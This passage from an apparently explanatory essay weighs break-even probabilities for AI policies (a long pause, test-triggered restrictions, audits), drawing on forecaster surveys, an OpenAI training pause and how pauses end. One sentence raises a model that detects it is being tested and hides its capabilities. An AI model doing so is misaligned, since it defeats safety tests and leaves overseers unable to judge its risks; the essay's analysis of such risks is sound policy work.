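| Long pause | 50% | 20% | Never worth it |
| Restrictions triggered by tests | 40% | 1% | 10% |
| Audits and incident reports | 5% | 0.8% | 8% |

For a catastrophe that means a loss of 50 units, all three break-even probabilities lie between 0.1 and 25 percent. If the official cannot rule out the sceptics' 0.1 percent, she does not know that even the audits are worthwhile. She only has to rule out estimates up to about 1 percent to justify the audits or the restrictions, but she has to rule out everything up to 20 percent, twice the median answer in AI Impacts' latest survey, to justify the pause.

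The last column helps more, because forecasters disagree less about the disasters it covers. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI causing 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, which is similar to the Illinois law's definition of catastrophic, and the lowest group median was 35 percent. If the loss from such a disaster is 5 units, that median is well above the break-even probabilities for restrictions and audits, and the official might know that the true probability is above them too. But if the loss is only 1 unit, the break-even probabilities are 50 and 40 percent, both above the lowest median.

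The official also needs to know about each policy's effects. For audits, she needs to know that inspectors will get honest records. For restrictions, she needs to know that the tests catch most dangerous models, which is doubtful if a model can detect that it is being tested and hide what it can do.

A pause is the most demanding in this respect too, because its effect depends on people she does not control. If companies in other countries carried on and the pause removed only a tenth of the risk, the break-even probability would be 5/(0.1 × 50) = 100 percent. Even if a catastrophe were otherwise certain, the pause would only break even. OpenAI's framework allows for a similar problem. If a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided, among other conditions, that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

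This does not count against every pause. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its controls. It held back its largest planned training run for longer, and later reported restarting it on 28 August, when new safety requirements were in place. To justify this, the company needed to know that its controls had failed, which it knew from the incident, and that it could improve them.

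How a pause ends also determines who has the burden of proof while it lasts. If it ends on a fixed date, people who want to extend it must justify the extension. If it ends when developers meet a list of security requirements, they must show that they have met them, which they can do. But if it lasts until someone knows that AI will not cause a catastrophe, it may never end, because perhaps nobody will ever know that.
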